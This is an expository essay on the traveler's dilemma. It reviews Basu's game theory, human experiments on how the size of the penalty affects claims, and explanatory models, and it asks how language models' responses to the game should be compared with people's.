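# The traveler's dilemma as a test of language models: does a human-like response to the penalty show reasoning or recall?

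## What is the traveler's dilemma, and why should the penalty not matter in theory?

The traveler's dilemma is a game in which two players each name a number without knowing the other's. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, but the player who named it also gets a bonus, and the player who went higher takes a penalty of the same size. The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the game in *The Traveler's Dilemma* (1994), a paper in the *American Economic Review*, as a case where careful reasoning about self-interest leads to an answer that hardly anyone would act on. Economists have since run the game with people in laboratories, and researchers have more recently tested it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

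Basu retold the story for a general audience in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. Lucy and Pete fly home from a Pacific island with identical antiques, and the airline damages both. The airline's manager doesn't know what the antiques are worth and expects the travelers to exaggerate if he simply asks. So he has each of them write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the numbers match, he pays each traveler that amount. If they differ, he takes the lower number as the true price and pays the traveler who wrote it 2 dollars more than that, and the other 2 dollars less. If Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, Lucy gets 48 dollars and Pete gets 44.

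The number a player writes is the *claim*. The amount that the manager adds on one side and subtracts on the other is the *penalty*, written R (one number sets both the bonus and the deduction). A player who claims x against an opponent who claims y receives:

- x + R if x is lower than y
- x if the two claims are equal
- y − R if x is higher than y

In the last case, the formula does not include the player's own number, so Pete would have got the same 44 dollars by writing 47 instead of 100.

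### From 100 down to 2

With R = 2, the three highest claims earn these amounts against a selection of opposing claims:

| Own claim | Against 100 | Against 99 | Against 98 | Against 97 | Against 50 | Against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 48 | 0 |
| 99 | 101 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 48 | 0 |
| 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 48 | 0 |

The first two rows show that claims of 99 and 100 earn the same against an opponent who claims 98 or less, but 99 earns more against an opponent who claims 99 or 100. Game theorists say that 99 *weakly dominates* 100, because it never earns less, whatever the other player does, and earns more in at least one case. A player who cares only about money therefore has no reason to claim 100. Halpern and Pass also start their account of the game with this point in *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008).

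In the third row, 98 does not weakly dominate 99, because it earns a dollar less against an opponent who claims 100. But if Lucy thinks Pete is sensible, she does not expect him to claim 100. With that column removed, 98 is never worse than 99 and sometimes better, so 99 is removed too. Then 97 dominates 98, and so on down. Removing dominated options and repeating the process on the smaller game that remains is called *iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies*. After 98 removals, the only claim left is 2. Lucy and Pete each receive 2 dollars, though they would have received 100 each if both had claimed 100. Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler’s Dilemma*, call the descent the "stairway to hell".

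Lucy has to assume more to rule out each lower number. To rule out 100, she only has to understand her own payoffs. To rule out 99, she has to believe that Pete has ruled out 100, and to rule out 98, she has to believe that Pete believes she has ruled out 100 too. Game theorists usually justify all the steps with a single assumption, *common knowledge of rationality*, which means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Basu suspects that this assumption will have to be abandoned. In a short note in Scientific American, he compares it to the set that contains everything, which early set theorists took for granted until they traced several paradoxes back to it.

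*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) warns that iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies can give different results depending on the order of removal, and that it can remove Nash equilibria. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Any equilibrium of the game left after elimination is also an equilibrium of the original game, so the chain from 100 to 2 does establish that a pair of 2s is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

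### Where the penalty drops out

A direct check settles that, and it also shows what R is doing. Take any pair of claims:

- If they differ, the higher claimant is getting the lower claim minus R. By coming down to match the lower claim, that player would gain R.
- If they are equal and above the minimum, either player can undercut by one. That replaces a payoff of x with x − 1 + R, a gain of R − 1.
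- If both are at the minimum, neither player can go lower, and going higher costs R.

So for every R above 1, the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to make the lowest allowed claim (the *equilibrium claim*).

If Lucy knew that Pete would claim 80, her best reply would be 79, whether R was 2, 20 or 50. A larger penalty raises what she earns by undercutting him (81 dollars, then 99, then 129) without changing which claim is best. An equilibrium is a pair of claims that are best replies to each other, so a number that never affects the best reply cannot affect the equilibrium. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a University of Virginia teaching page, also states that the prediction is independent of R. Basu's article goes through several other standard solution concepts, including perfect equilibrium and rationalizability, and they all lead to 2.

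The condition that R is above 1 matters, though. If R is exactly 1, undercutting a claim of 100 by 1 earns 99 + 1, the same as matching it. Neither player gains by moving away from a matching claim, so every pair of equal claims is a Nash equilibrium. Elimination still runs all the way down to 2, because 99 continues to do better than 100 against an opponent who claims 99. This illustrates the primer's warning, since the procedure discards 98 equilibria.

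If the penalty is below 1 dollar, undercutting by a dollar loses money. As long as there is some penalty, each claim is then the only best reply to itself, so elimination cannot begin. With no penalty, both players receive the lower claim, and 100 is at least as good as any other claim. The threshold is 1 dollar because the manager insists on whole dollars. If he accepted claims in cents, any penalty above one cent would make undercutting profitable. Once the penalty exceeds the smallest step between claims, raising it further therefore doesn't change the theory's prediction.

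In one-shot games, which have no past or future rounds, people claim far more than the equilibrium claim when R is small, and their claims fall toward it as R grows. That fall is the *penalty effect*. These results contradict the theory on both how high people claim and whether the penalty should affect their claims. The penalty effect is more informative here because a high claim could come from someone who never saw the logic of undercutting, or who liked a round number, but neither explains why the same person would claim less when the penalty goes up.

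Basu himself thought that players who make high claims have a point. In a passage from his 1994 paper, reproduced in Futility Closet's *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2013), he wrote that there is "something very rational" about rejecting the pair of 2s and expecting the opponent to reject it as well. But this is hard to turn into a theory. Suppose two ruthless players each expect the other to claim something from 90 to 99. Then neither should claim 99, because 98 does at least as well against every number in that range. Both can work this out, so they rule out 99. The same reasoning then rules out 98, and so on down. Basu concluded that "the large numbers a ruthless player might choose" is not a well-defined set, and he left the problem open.

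### Why a high claim counts as cooperation

The bonus for one player equals the deduction from the other, so the two travelers together always receive twice the lower claim, whatever the value of R. They receive a total of 200 dollars if both claim 100, 198 if one claims 99 and the other 100, and 4 if both claim 2. If Lucy lowers her claim from 100 to 99 while Pete claims 100, she gains one dollar and he loses three.

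This is why the literature describes high claims as cooperative. Li, Yu and Lin (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game*, call the player with the larger claim the cooperator and the other the defector, because two large claims produce a large total. Ramírez and colleagues state explicitly that cooperation in this sense need not involve any interest in the other player's welfare. A traveler can claim 97 purely out of greed if she expects the other's claim to be close to that.

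The vocabulary comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects, questioned separately, can each stay silent or incriminate the other. Each does better by incriminating the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both incriminate. Basu pointed out that the traveler's dilemma becomes this game when the manager allows only two claims, 2 and 3. If both travelers make the same claim, each gets that amount in dollars. If the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 4 dollars and the other gets nothing. Claiming 2 is therefore better whether the other traveler claims 3 (4 dollars instead of 3) or 2 (2 dollars instead of 0).

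In the full game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player's best choice depends on what she expects the other player to do. A claim of 2 is the best reply only to a claim of 2 or 3. Against a claim of 100, it earns 4 dollars, while a claim of 99 would earn 101.

Whether a two-claim version is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the gap between the claims. The low claim plus the bonus, R, has to exceed the high claim, or players have no reason to undercut. *Beliefs about others' intentions determine whether cooperation is the faster choice* uses a two-price version that meets this condition. Ramírez and colleagues state the general rule that any two whole-number claims at most R − 1 apart form a prisoner's dilemma. Claims further apart form a coordination game, where each player does best by matching the other and both prefer to match on the high number. If the only possible claims were 2 and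 100 and the penalty were 2, nobody would undercut a claim of 100, since that would mean giving up 96 dollars.

So the penalty changes how many pairs of claims form a prisoner's dilemma, even though it doesn't change the equilibrium. The 99 claims from 2 to 100 make 4,851 pairs. At R = 2, only the 98 pairs of adjacent claims are prisoner's dilemmas. At R = 20, 1,691 pairs are, about a third of the total. In any experiment that reduces the game to two claims, the gap between the claims and the penalty together determine which game the players face, so the experimenter has to choose both.

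### Language models as players

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next in a text. A *base model* has learned only this task, from a very large body of writing. Developers usually then train it further on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for correct answers. This *post-training* produces an assistant that follows instructions. Researchers can test either kind of model on the traveler's dilemma by describing the game in a prompt, then asking for a claim or reading off the probabilities the model assigns to different continuations.

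One reason to give models an experiment that economists designed for people is that human results already exist for comparison. Some researchers have also hoped that models could stand in for human subjects in social science. Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, had a more practical interest in robots that work alongside people. Someone carrying a heavy box who asks for help doesn't specify how hard to push or in which direction, so the request only works if the helper already has similar preferences about how to do it. Roberts and colleagues wanted to know whether any openly available models have such preferences, and they reported that two of them, Solar and Mistral, shift toward the lower claim when the penalty rises, as people do.

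A model could match people's response to the penalty in at least three ways. It might reason by working out the payoffs, forming an expectation of what the other traveler will claim, and choosing accordingly. It might recall the answer, since people have been writing about this game since 1994 and the answer may be in the training text. Or it might simply pick the option with the larger payoff printed next to it, without considering what the other player will do. Undercutting a claim of 100 dollars by one dollar earns 101 dollars when the penalty is 2 and 119 when it is 20, while matching the claim earns 100, so comparing these payoffs would also favor the lower claim more strongly as the penalty rises. All three are compatible with claims falling as the penalty rises, so it is hard to tell which one produced the fall.

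## How do people's claims change when the penalty changes?

The best-known evidence for the penalty effect comes from *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* (1999), which reports an experiment that Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt ran at the University of Virginia. The players were economics students who received 6 dollars for taking part and kept whatever they earned in the game. Claims had to be between 80 and 200 cents, so the equilibrium claim was 80 cents whatever the penalty.

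Each session had about ten to twelve students, who played ten rounds at one penalty and then moved to a second part with a different one. The experimenters paired the students at random at the start of every round. That made it hard to build up an understanding with any one partner, but everyone could learn from round to round what other people tended to claim. In the first part, the average claims were roughly these:

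| Penalty (cents) | Average claim in round 1 (cents) | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | about 180 | rose slightly |
| 20 and 25 | between 100 and 150 | stayed in that band |
| 50 | somewhat above 120 | fell close to 80 |
| 80 | about 120 | fell close to 80 by the last four rounds |

In round 1, before anyone had seen another person's claim, the average claim was already about 60 cents lower at a penalty of 80 than at a penalty of 5, a difference of half the 120-cent range of possible claims. By the final rounds, the gap had grown to 100 cents or more. In Scientific American, Basu presents the repeated rounds as a test of whether people would learn to play the equilibrium if it wasn't their first instinct. They did when the penalty was large, but their claims drifted toward 200 when it was small.

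So in the experiment, the penalty had an initial effect on people's claims and a larger effect that built up with experience. A language model that gives one claim in reply to one prompt has had no rounds to learn from, so the fair comparison is with people's claims in round 1.

### Games played only once

The Virginia students knew even in round 1 that more rounds were coming, but in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Goeree and Holt had people play the game only once. Claims could range from 180 to 300, and the penalty was either 5 or 180. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, which uses their results to test a theory of cooperation, reports that about 80% of players claimed between 290 and 300 at the low penalty. At the high penalty, about 80% chose the equilibrium claim of 180. Goeree and Holt report an average claim of 280 at the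 low penalty, though the later paper gives 295.

This is about as large a penalty effect as the game allows, but the high penalty is also extreme. At 180, it exceeds the 120 between the lowest and highest claims. A player who claims 180 gets 360 against anyone who claims more, while two players who both claim 300 get 300 each. Any two claims then form a prisoner's dilemma. With a penalty of 5, this is true only of claims at most 4 apart. The experiment shows that people respond to the penalty without any chance to learn, but not how their claims fall as the penalty rises from 5 to 180.

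The economist Ariel Rubinstein used the same range and the low penalty in a web survey between 2002 and 2004. About 2,500 people from seven countries answered, unpaid, before attending one of his lectures. According to Basu's account in Scientific American, 55% claimed the maximum of 300 and fewer than one in seven claimed 180. The answers were very similar across countries. High claims at a low penalty therefore don't seem to depend on real money, which helps the comparison with language models, since they don't play for money either. Rubinstein didn't try a high penalty, so his survey doesn't show whether unpaid people would lower their claims at a higher one.

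The most informative one-shot data on penalties between the extremes come from a classroom in Strasbourg. In *Traveler's dilemma*, Umbhauer (2019) had 218 students choose claims from 2 to 100, once with a penalty of 5 and once with a penalty of 35. Because the same students made both choices, differences between groups can't explain the change in claims.

| | Penalty 5 | Penalty 35 |
|---|---|---|
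| Mean claim | 78.1 | 40.9 |
| Median claim | 87 | 35 |
| Standard deviation | 26 | 29.3 |
| Share claiming 2 | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| Share claiming 10 or less | 4.1% | 22.9% |
| Most common claim | 100 (28.9%) | 50 (11.5%) |

The mean claim fell by 37, but only about a tenth of the students chose the equilibrium claim of 2 at the high penalty. The standard deviation, which measures how far claims typically lie from their mean, was large in both games. At the low penalty, 41% of the students claimed 95 or more. There was no clear favorite at the high penalty, where about a tenth of the students chose 35, slightly more chose 50, and another tenth chose 99 or 100. Umbhauer describes the students in this game as "completely disoriented". Their average claim of 41 is therefore a misleading guide to what a typical person does at this penalty.

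### An experiment with no effect in the first round

Not every experiment finds an immediate response. Morone and Morone (2012), in *Individual and Group Behaviours in the Traveller's Dilemma*, ran ten-round games at the University of Bari with claims from 40 to 200 and penalties of 2, 25 and 40. Players met a randomly chosen partner in each round. Each penalty had its own set of 20 students playing as individuals. Another 40 students at each penalty played as two-person groups, whose members stayed anonymous and agreed on a claim by computer. A further 20 individuals at each penalty had first earned 200 in an unrelated task, and then had to claim their pay through the game. The median claims in the first round were:

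| Penalty | Individuals | Two-person groups | Individuals who had earned 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5 | 65 | 42 |
| 25 | 124.5 | 58.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 118.5 | 64 | 100.5 |

None of the three columns shows a penalty effect. Among individuals, the median claim is even lowest at the lowest penalty. Morone and Morone tested the differences between penalties within each column and found none significant at the 1% level, a strict threshold for such small samples.

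The effect appeared only as the rounds went on. The individuals' claims rose over time at a penalty of 2, rose more slowly at 25 and fell at 40. Morone and Morone fitted straight lines to these claims, and in round ten the lines reach about 165, 146 and 62 respectively.

This result probably shouldn't count much against a one-shot penalty effect. The claims at a penalty of 40 are in the middle of the range, about where other experiments would lead one to expect them. The claims at a penalty of 2 are the unexpected ones. In other experiments, people with so little to lose from being undercut mostly claimed close to the maximum, but these 20 students didn't. A small and unusual group could produce that. Still, given this result, we shouldn't assume that every group of 20 people will show the effect on their first try, or that every set of 20 samples from a model will.

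As a human benchmark for language models, Roberts and colleagues cite Becker, Carter and Naeve for the finding that people choose claims in the mid-90s, and a 2014 paper by Morone, Morone and Germani for the finding that people move toward the equilibrium when the penalty rises. In a 2012 paper by two of the same three authors, that movement took several rounds of play to emerge, which complicates the comparison with a model that answers once. Goeree and Holt's experiment or Umbhauer's would be a closer human comparison.

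Two-person groups claimed much less than individuals from the start. Morone and Morone interpret this as groups behaving more rationally, meaning closer to the equilibrium. At a penalty of 40, the groups' median claim fell quickly to the equilibrium claim of 40. At a penalty of 25, groups' claims drifted down while individuals' claims drifted up.

The groups' median claim rose toward 200 when the penalty was 2, but about 40% of the groups claimed close to the minimum in every round. The other 60% jumped between low and high claims. It is doubtful that the groups were being rational, since a claim near 40 earns very little when many other groups claim far more.

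### Game theorists at a low penalty

One explanation for high claims is that people don't see the logic that leads to the lowest claim. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, tested this by inviting members of the Game Theory Society, who could certainly follow that logic. They played the original version, with claims from 2 to 100 and a penalty of 2. Virtually all of the 51 participants were professional game theorists.

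Each player submitted either a single number or several numbers with a probability for each, and the experimenters matched this strategy against those of the other 50 players. Players also had to state what they believed their opponents would do on average. The experimenters drew one player at random and paid that player 20 dollars times their average payoff, which was 85, for a total of 1,700 dollars.

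Forty-five of the 51 sent in a single number. Of these, as Basu reports in Scientific American:

- 3 chose the equilibrium claim of 2
- 23 chose a number from 95 to 99
- 10 chose 100, the claim that 99 weakly dominates

*A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* reports that 38 of the 45 players claimed between 90 and 100. Only four claimed between 3 and 89.

Becker and colleagues also found that very few entrants expected the equilibrium, which helps explain the high claims. Someone who expects the others to claim amounts in the 90s would give up about 90 dollars per game by claiming 2. The ten entrants who claimed 100 are harder to explain.

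This experiment shows that knowing the theory doesn't lower people's claims when the penalty is small. A language model that answered 2 in this version of the game because 2 is the equilibrium would therefore be unlike most game theorists and most students. The experiment used only one penalty, so it can't show whether experts respond to the penalty more or less than students do.

### The same penalty, described differently

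Describing a game differently can change people's claims even when the choices and payoffs stay the same, although standard theory treats it as the same game. Three experiments show how large the change can be.

In *Cooperating Over Losses and Competing Over Gains*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2017) had students in Toulouse play a gain version and a loss version of the game, both with a penalty of 3 euros. In the gain version, students could claim from 3 to 8 euros. In the loss version, each student received 11 euros in cash at the start and could claim from −8 to −3. If both players claimed −3 in the loss version, each would keep 8 euros, the same amount they would get if both claimed 8 in the gain version.

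In the first experiment, 34 students played the gain version for five rounds and 32 played the loss version, with a new partner each time. Most claims in the gain version were at the minimum. Claims in the loss version were more spread out, and the most common one was in the middle of the range. By round five, the average claim was 3.51 euros in the gain version and 4.96 in the loss version, once the 11 euros are added back. A second experiment lasted ten rounds, and claims in both versions converged on the equilibrium claim by the end.

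When Ispano and Schwardmann cut the penalty to 0.50 euros, claims rose in both versions, as expected from the penalty effect, but they were now slightly higher when the payoffs were described as gains than as losses. The drop in claims from the low penalty to the high one was also larger with gains. The description of the payoffs therefore changed the size of the penalty effect as well as the level of the claims.

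Most experiments leave out the true value of the luggage in Basu's story. Umbhauer had her 218 students play two more games in which everyone knew that the luggage was worth 70. The payoffs still depended only on the two claims and the penalty, but the students' choices changed a great deal.

The mean claim fell by 24, from 71.6 at a penalty of 5 to 47.2 at a penalty of 35, compared with a fall of 37 when the students knew nothing about the value. Claims bunched around a few numbers. At the low penalty, 32% of the students chose 69 or 70, and another 17% chose 64 or 65. At the high penalty, 27% chose 34 or 35, and 20% chose 69 or 70. If the other traveler claims more, a claim of 65 returns exactly 70 when the bonus is 5, and so does a claim of 35 when the bonus is 35. Many students therefore seem to have been trying to recover the value of the luggage, with or without the bonus.

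The average claim of 47 at the high penalty again describes people's choices poorly. Umbhauer divides the students into 141 who claimed 52 or less, averaging 33, and 77 who claimed more, averaging 73. Hardly anyone claimed close to 47, apart from a few who chose numbers around 50.

Umbhauer tested whether students chose 70 out of honesty by having the same students claim from an airline that paid whatever they asked. With luggage worth 70, the mean claim was 91, and only about a fifth asked for 70 or less. She concludes that the luggage's value works mainly as a *focal point*, a number that stands out enough for people to expect one another to claim close to it.

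Morone and Morone also expected 200 to act as a focal point for the students in Bari who had earned that amount before the game. Since 200 was the highest allowed claim, this should have raised claims, but in the first round earning the 200 lowered them. Whether a salient number attracts claims seems to depend on how players come across it, and the effect would be hard to predict.

Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, changed only the order of moves. Between September and November 2025, 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California played one-shot games with claims from 4 to 8, in steps of 0.5, and a penalty of 1. In one game, both players chose at the same time. In the other, one player chose first and the second chose without seeing the first player's claim. Standard theory predicts no difference between the games, because neither player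 had more information in the second.

Players who moved at the same time claimed 5.94 on average, and 26% chose the equilibrium claim of 4. First movers claimed 5.57 on average, and 37% chose 4. Second movers claimed 6.14 on average, and 15% chose 4. Capra and her co-authors had considered a theory in which first movers act as though the second mover could see their claim. It predicts that first movers will claim the maximum, because they expect to be undercut whatever they claim. But first movers claimed less on average than either of the other groups.

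The difference in average claims is modest (p = 0.039), and I would want to see it repeated before relying on its size.

Still, it comes from a change that many people writing instructions or a prompt would not consider a change to the game.

### Human results by relative penalty

A penalty of 5 is small when claims can run from 80 to 200, but it would be very large if they could only run from 4 to 8. To make the experiments easier to compare, we can divide the penalty by the difference between the highest and lowest allowed claims, which gives the relative penalty. The last column of the table puts claims on a similar scale, where 0% is the equilibrium claim and 100% is the highest allowed claim. All rows are for individuals who played for gains, chose their claims at the same time and had no information about the value of the luggage.

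| Relative penalty | Study | Allowed claims | Penalty | Typical claim | Position in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Morone and Morone, round 1 | 40–200 | 2 | median 99.5 | 37% |
| 2% | Becker and colleagues, one-shot | 2–100 | 2 | median from 95 to 99 | 95–99% |
| 4% | Virginia (1999), round 1 | 80–200 | 5 | mean about 180 | 83% |
| 4% | Goeree and Holt, one-shot | 180–300 | 5 | mean 280 | 83% |
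| 4% | Rubinstein, one-shot, unpaid | 180–300 | 5 | median 300 | 100% |
| 5% | Umbhauer, one-shot | 2–100 | 5 | mean 78.1 | 78% |
| 8% | Virginia (1999), round 1 | 80–200 | 10 | mean about 180 | 83% |
| 16% | Morone and Morone, round 1 | 40–200 | 25 | median 124.5 | 53% |
| 17% and 21% | Virginia (1999), all rounds | 80–200 | 20 and 25 | means from 100 to 150 | 17–58% |
| 25% | Morone and Morone, round 1 | 40–200 | 40 | median 118.5 | 49% |
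| 25% | Capra and colleagues (2025), one-shot | 4–8 | 1 | mean 5.94 | 49% |
| 36% | Umbhauer, one-shot | 2–100 | 35 | mean 40.9 | 40% |
| 60% | Ispano and Schwardmann, round 5 | 3–8 | 3 | mean 3.51 | 10% |
| 67% | Virginia (1999), round 1 | 80–200 | 80 | mean about 120 | 33% |
| 67% | Virginia (1999), last four rounds | 80–200 | 80 | mean close to 80 | about 0% |
| 150% | Goeree and Holt, one-shot | 180–300 | 180 | about 80% chose 180 | 0% |

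Apart from the first row, claims are in the top quarter of the range when the relative penalty is small, near the middle once it reaches about a fifth, and close to the bottom when the penalty is at least as large as the range. The relative penalty is only a rough guide because the studies also differ in their players, stakes and number of possible claims, and the rows mix means and medians.

The direction of the change is the easiest part of people's behavior for a language model to match. A model that claims 100 at a low penalty and 99 at a high one moves in the right direction, but its claim falls by only 1, while the claims of Umbhauer's students fell by 37. The level of the claims matters too, since a model that goes from 30 to 2 would show a clear penalty effect but start far below where people start.

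The spread of claims is harder to match than the average, because very different sets of claims can have the same average. If a model answered 41 every time at a penalty of 35, it would match the mean in Strasbourg, even though almost none of the students made that claim. To test whether the spread matches, researchers need to compare many answers from the model, or the probabilities it gives to each claim, with the whole distribution of human claims.

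Comparisons between models and people also need to match the setting. A model's answer to a single prompt should be compared with people's claims in one-shot games and first rounds. The near-complete convergence on 80 in Virginia is a fair comparison only for models that have played several rounds and seen the results. The prompt should also follow the instructions people were given, including whether there is a story about luggage and whether the luggage has a known value. All of these experiments gave people at least nine possible claims, so they provide no direct benchmark for a model that has to choose between two.

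In each of these experiments, both players faced the same penalty. Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied the two players' penalties separately in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, which helps explain why people respond to the penalty.

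## Why do people respond to the penalty?

The equilibrium argument depends on each traveler knowing, or working out, exactly what the other will claim. If a traveler is unsure, the size of the penalty matters even if they care only about money.

Suppose claims can run from 80 to 200, and a player thinks the other is equally likely to claim 80, 120, 160 or 200. Only four claims are worth considering: 199, 159 and 119, which each sit one below a possible opposing claim, and 80, the minimum. Their expected payoffs are:

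| Own claim | Expected payoff, R = 5 | Expected payoff, R = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | **137.25** | 99.75 |
| 159 | 129.50 | 129.50 |
| 119 | 111.75 | **149.25** |
| 80 | 83.75 | 140.00 |

A player who claims 199 wins the bonus only if the other player claims 200, and pays the penalty in the other three cases. That risk is worth taking when the penalty is 5 but not when it is 80. A player who claims 119 wins the bonus in three of the four cases. A player who claims 159 wins the bonus in two cases and pays the penalty in two, so the penalty cancels out and the expected payoff is the same in both columns. With these beliefs, the best claim is 199 for penalties up to 20, 159 up to 40, 119 up to 116, and 80 only at still higher penalties.

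The same trade-off holds for other beliefs. Raising a claim by 1 adds 1 to the payoff whenever the other player has claimed more than the old amount. But it also costs R if the other player has claimed exactly the old amount, because a tie becomes a loss, or exactly the new amount, because a win becomes a tie. If every whole number from 80 to 200 is equally likely, raising the claim increases the expected payoff until the claim is 2R below the maximum. The best claim is then about 190 at a penalty of 5, 160 at a penalty of 20, and the minimum at a penalty of 60 or more.

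So uncertainty about the other player is enough to produce a penalty effect, even without altruism or any mistake about the rules. The theories below differ mainly in where that uncertainty comes from and how much each player reasons about the other.

### Players who make mistakes, and expect them

*Quantal response equilibrium* is the explanation most closely tied to the Virginia experiment, and two of that experiment's authors, Goeree and Holt, helped to develop it. It keeps the idea of equilibrium but replaces perfect choice with noisy choice. Each player usually picks good options, sometimes picks worse ones, and makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. In the most common version, the probability of making a claim x is

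P(x) = exp(λ · U(x)) / Σ exp(λ · U(z))

where U(x) is the expected payoff from claiming x, and the sum runs over every allowed claim z. The parameter λ measures precision, so a low λ means a lot of noise. At λ = 0, all claims are equally likely, and as λ grows without limit, choices approach the exact best reply. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, compare precisions of 0.2 and 2 for a choice between two options. If one option is worth 1 more than the other, a player with λ = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time and a player with λ = 2 picks it 88% of the time. If it is worth 10 more, the figures are 88% and practically 100%.

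This is an equilibrium because U(x) depends on how the other player chooses, and players' beliefs about that must match the noisy choices people actually make. In the traveler's dilemma, this lets small errors build on one another. At a low penalty, overshooting the other player's claim costs little, so people do it often. Each player can then expect high claims, which makes a high claim worth more. At a high penalty, overshooting costs a lot, so people do it less, and the incentive to undercut lowers claims.

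With payoffs in cents and λ set at 0.1, the formula predicts average claims in the Virginia game of about 181 for a penalty of 5, 137 for 25, 98 for 50 and 89 for 80. This value of λ is a round number rather than a fitted estimate, but it roughly reproduces the students' claims in the later rounds, though the predictions are somewhat too high at the largest penalties. It does less well in round 1 at a penalty of 80, where students claimed about 120 on average. A poorer fit in round 1 is to be expected, because the theory assumes that players already have accurate beliefs about each other.

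Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behavior in any game. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is true only if the errors can follow a different pattern for each option. Under the usual assumption that errors are independent and come from the same distribution, players must be more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. Researchers also normally fit one model to all the versions of a game in an experiment. Their reply seems right to me for average claims, since no single value of λ could have made them rise with the penalty. The shape of the distribution of claims is a harder test for the model, as an experiment in Canada showed.

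Evolutionary models of the game, in which players copy successful strategies or experiment with new ones, also include noise. Ramírez and colleagues argue that these models and the noisy-learning ones share a mechanism, which is diversity in players' claims. If everyone claims close to 2, players can compare only 2 with 3, and 2 earns more. If some players claim close to 100, others can see that high claims earn far more when two high claimants meet, and they can switch to high claims directly instead of raising their own one dollar at a time.

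### A fixed number of steps from a starting guess

*Level-k reasoning* drops the requirement that beliefs be accurate. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the opponent at all. A level-1 player best-replies to level 0, a level-2 player best-replies to level 1, and so on. Most people are assumed to stop after a step or two. The predictions depend on what people imagine a level-0 player would do, and in most games level 0 is usually assumed to pick every option with equal probability.

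In the traveler's dilemma, the choice of starting guess decides whether there is a penalty effect at all. With claims from 80 to 200:

- If level 0 claims the maximum, level 1 claims 199 and level 2 claims 198, whatever the penalty.
- If level 0 claims the midpoint, 140, level 1 claims 139 and level 2 claims 138, again whatever the penalty.
- If level 0 picks at random, level 1 claims 2R below the maximum or one more than that, and each further step takes off 1.

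The penalty affects a level-1 player's claim only if the player expects the opponent to choose at random, because only then is the player uncertain about the opponent's claim. A player who expects the opponent to claim the maximum will undercut that claim whatever the penalty.

David Freeman and Hanh Tong set out to find which starting guess people use. In their experiment, reported in Tong's *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2020), 60 people at Simon Fraser University each played 30 rounds without feedback between rounds. The lowest and highest allowed claims changed from round to round, so that someone who always started from the top of the range would show a different pattern of claims from someone who started from the middle. The penalty was 5 for the first ten rounds, 20 for the next ten, and 5 again for the last ten, and each set of ten rounds used the same ten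 ranges.

On a scale where 0 is the lowest allowed claim and 1 the highest, the average claim fell from 0.595 to 0.482 when the penalty went up, then rose to 0.624 when it came back down. Because claims recovered, the dip can't be a drift over time. The effect is modest, but a penalty of 20 was only an eighth to a fifth of the range of allowed claims.

Freeman and Tong identified the model that best fit each person's 30 claims. They classified 27% of people as playing the lowest claim, 33% as reasoning a limited number of steps, and 40% as not reasoning strategically. Of the 20 people who reasoned a limited number of steps, 11 started their reasoning from the top of the range, eight from the middle, and one from random play. Most of the non-strategic players claimed the maximum or the midpoint.

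Level-k can account for high claims, but it has trouble explaining the penalty effect, because nearly everyone who fitted it used a starting guess that makes the penalty irrelevant. The rules "claim the minimum", "claim the maximum" and "claim the midpoint" don't depend on the penalty either. Yet claims fell when the penalty rose. Either the noise in people's choices depends on the payoffs, as in *noisy introspection* (a version of level-k in which each step is a noisy reply instead of an exact one), or some people switched rules when the stakes changed. Assigning each person a single rule would hide such switching.

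Quantal response equilibrium also did poorly, and best described almost none of the 60. It predicts a smooth spread of claims with a peak below the maximum, but 21% of all claims were exactly at the maximum, 6% exactly at the midpoint and 19% exactly at the minimum. A theory like this can get the average right and still fail to account for these three clusters, which make up nearly half of the claims.

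### Avoiding the worst regret

Halpern and Pass assume much less about what players believe. In *Iterated Regret Minimization*, a player chooses her claim without assigning probabilities to the other player's claims. Her *regret* is the gap between what she got and the most she could have got against the claim the other player made. She works out the largest regret possible for each claim she could make, then picks a claim for which it is smallest.

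In Basu's version, with claims from 2 to 100 dollars and a penalty of 2, high claims are the cautious choice because they limit how much a player can regret her claim. Someone who claims 100 can never regret it by more than 3 dollars. If the other player claims 60, she receives 58, and she could have received at most 61, by claiming 59. Someone who claims 50 could regret it by 49 dollars, because against a claim of 100 she receives 52 when she could have received 101 by claiming 99.

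With a penalty of R, a player's regret can reach 2R − 1 for claiming more than the other player, and 99 − m for claiming m when the other player claims 100. For penalties up to 49, every claim from 100 − 2R to 100 has the same largest regret, and every lower claim has a larger one. If both players consider only claims in that range and again minimize their largest regret, the only claim left is 101 − 2R, which is 97 at a penalty of 2. The predicted claim falls by 2 for each unit added to the penalty and reaches the equilibrium claim of 2 at a penalty of 50.

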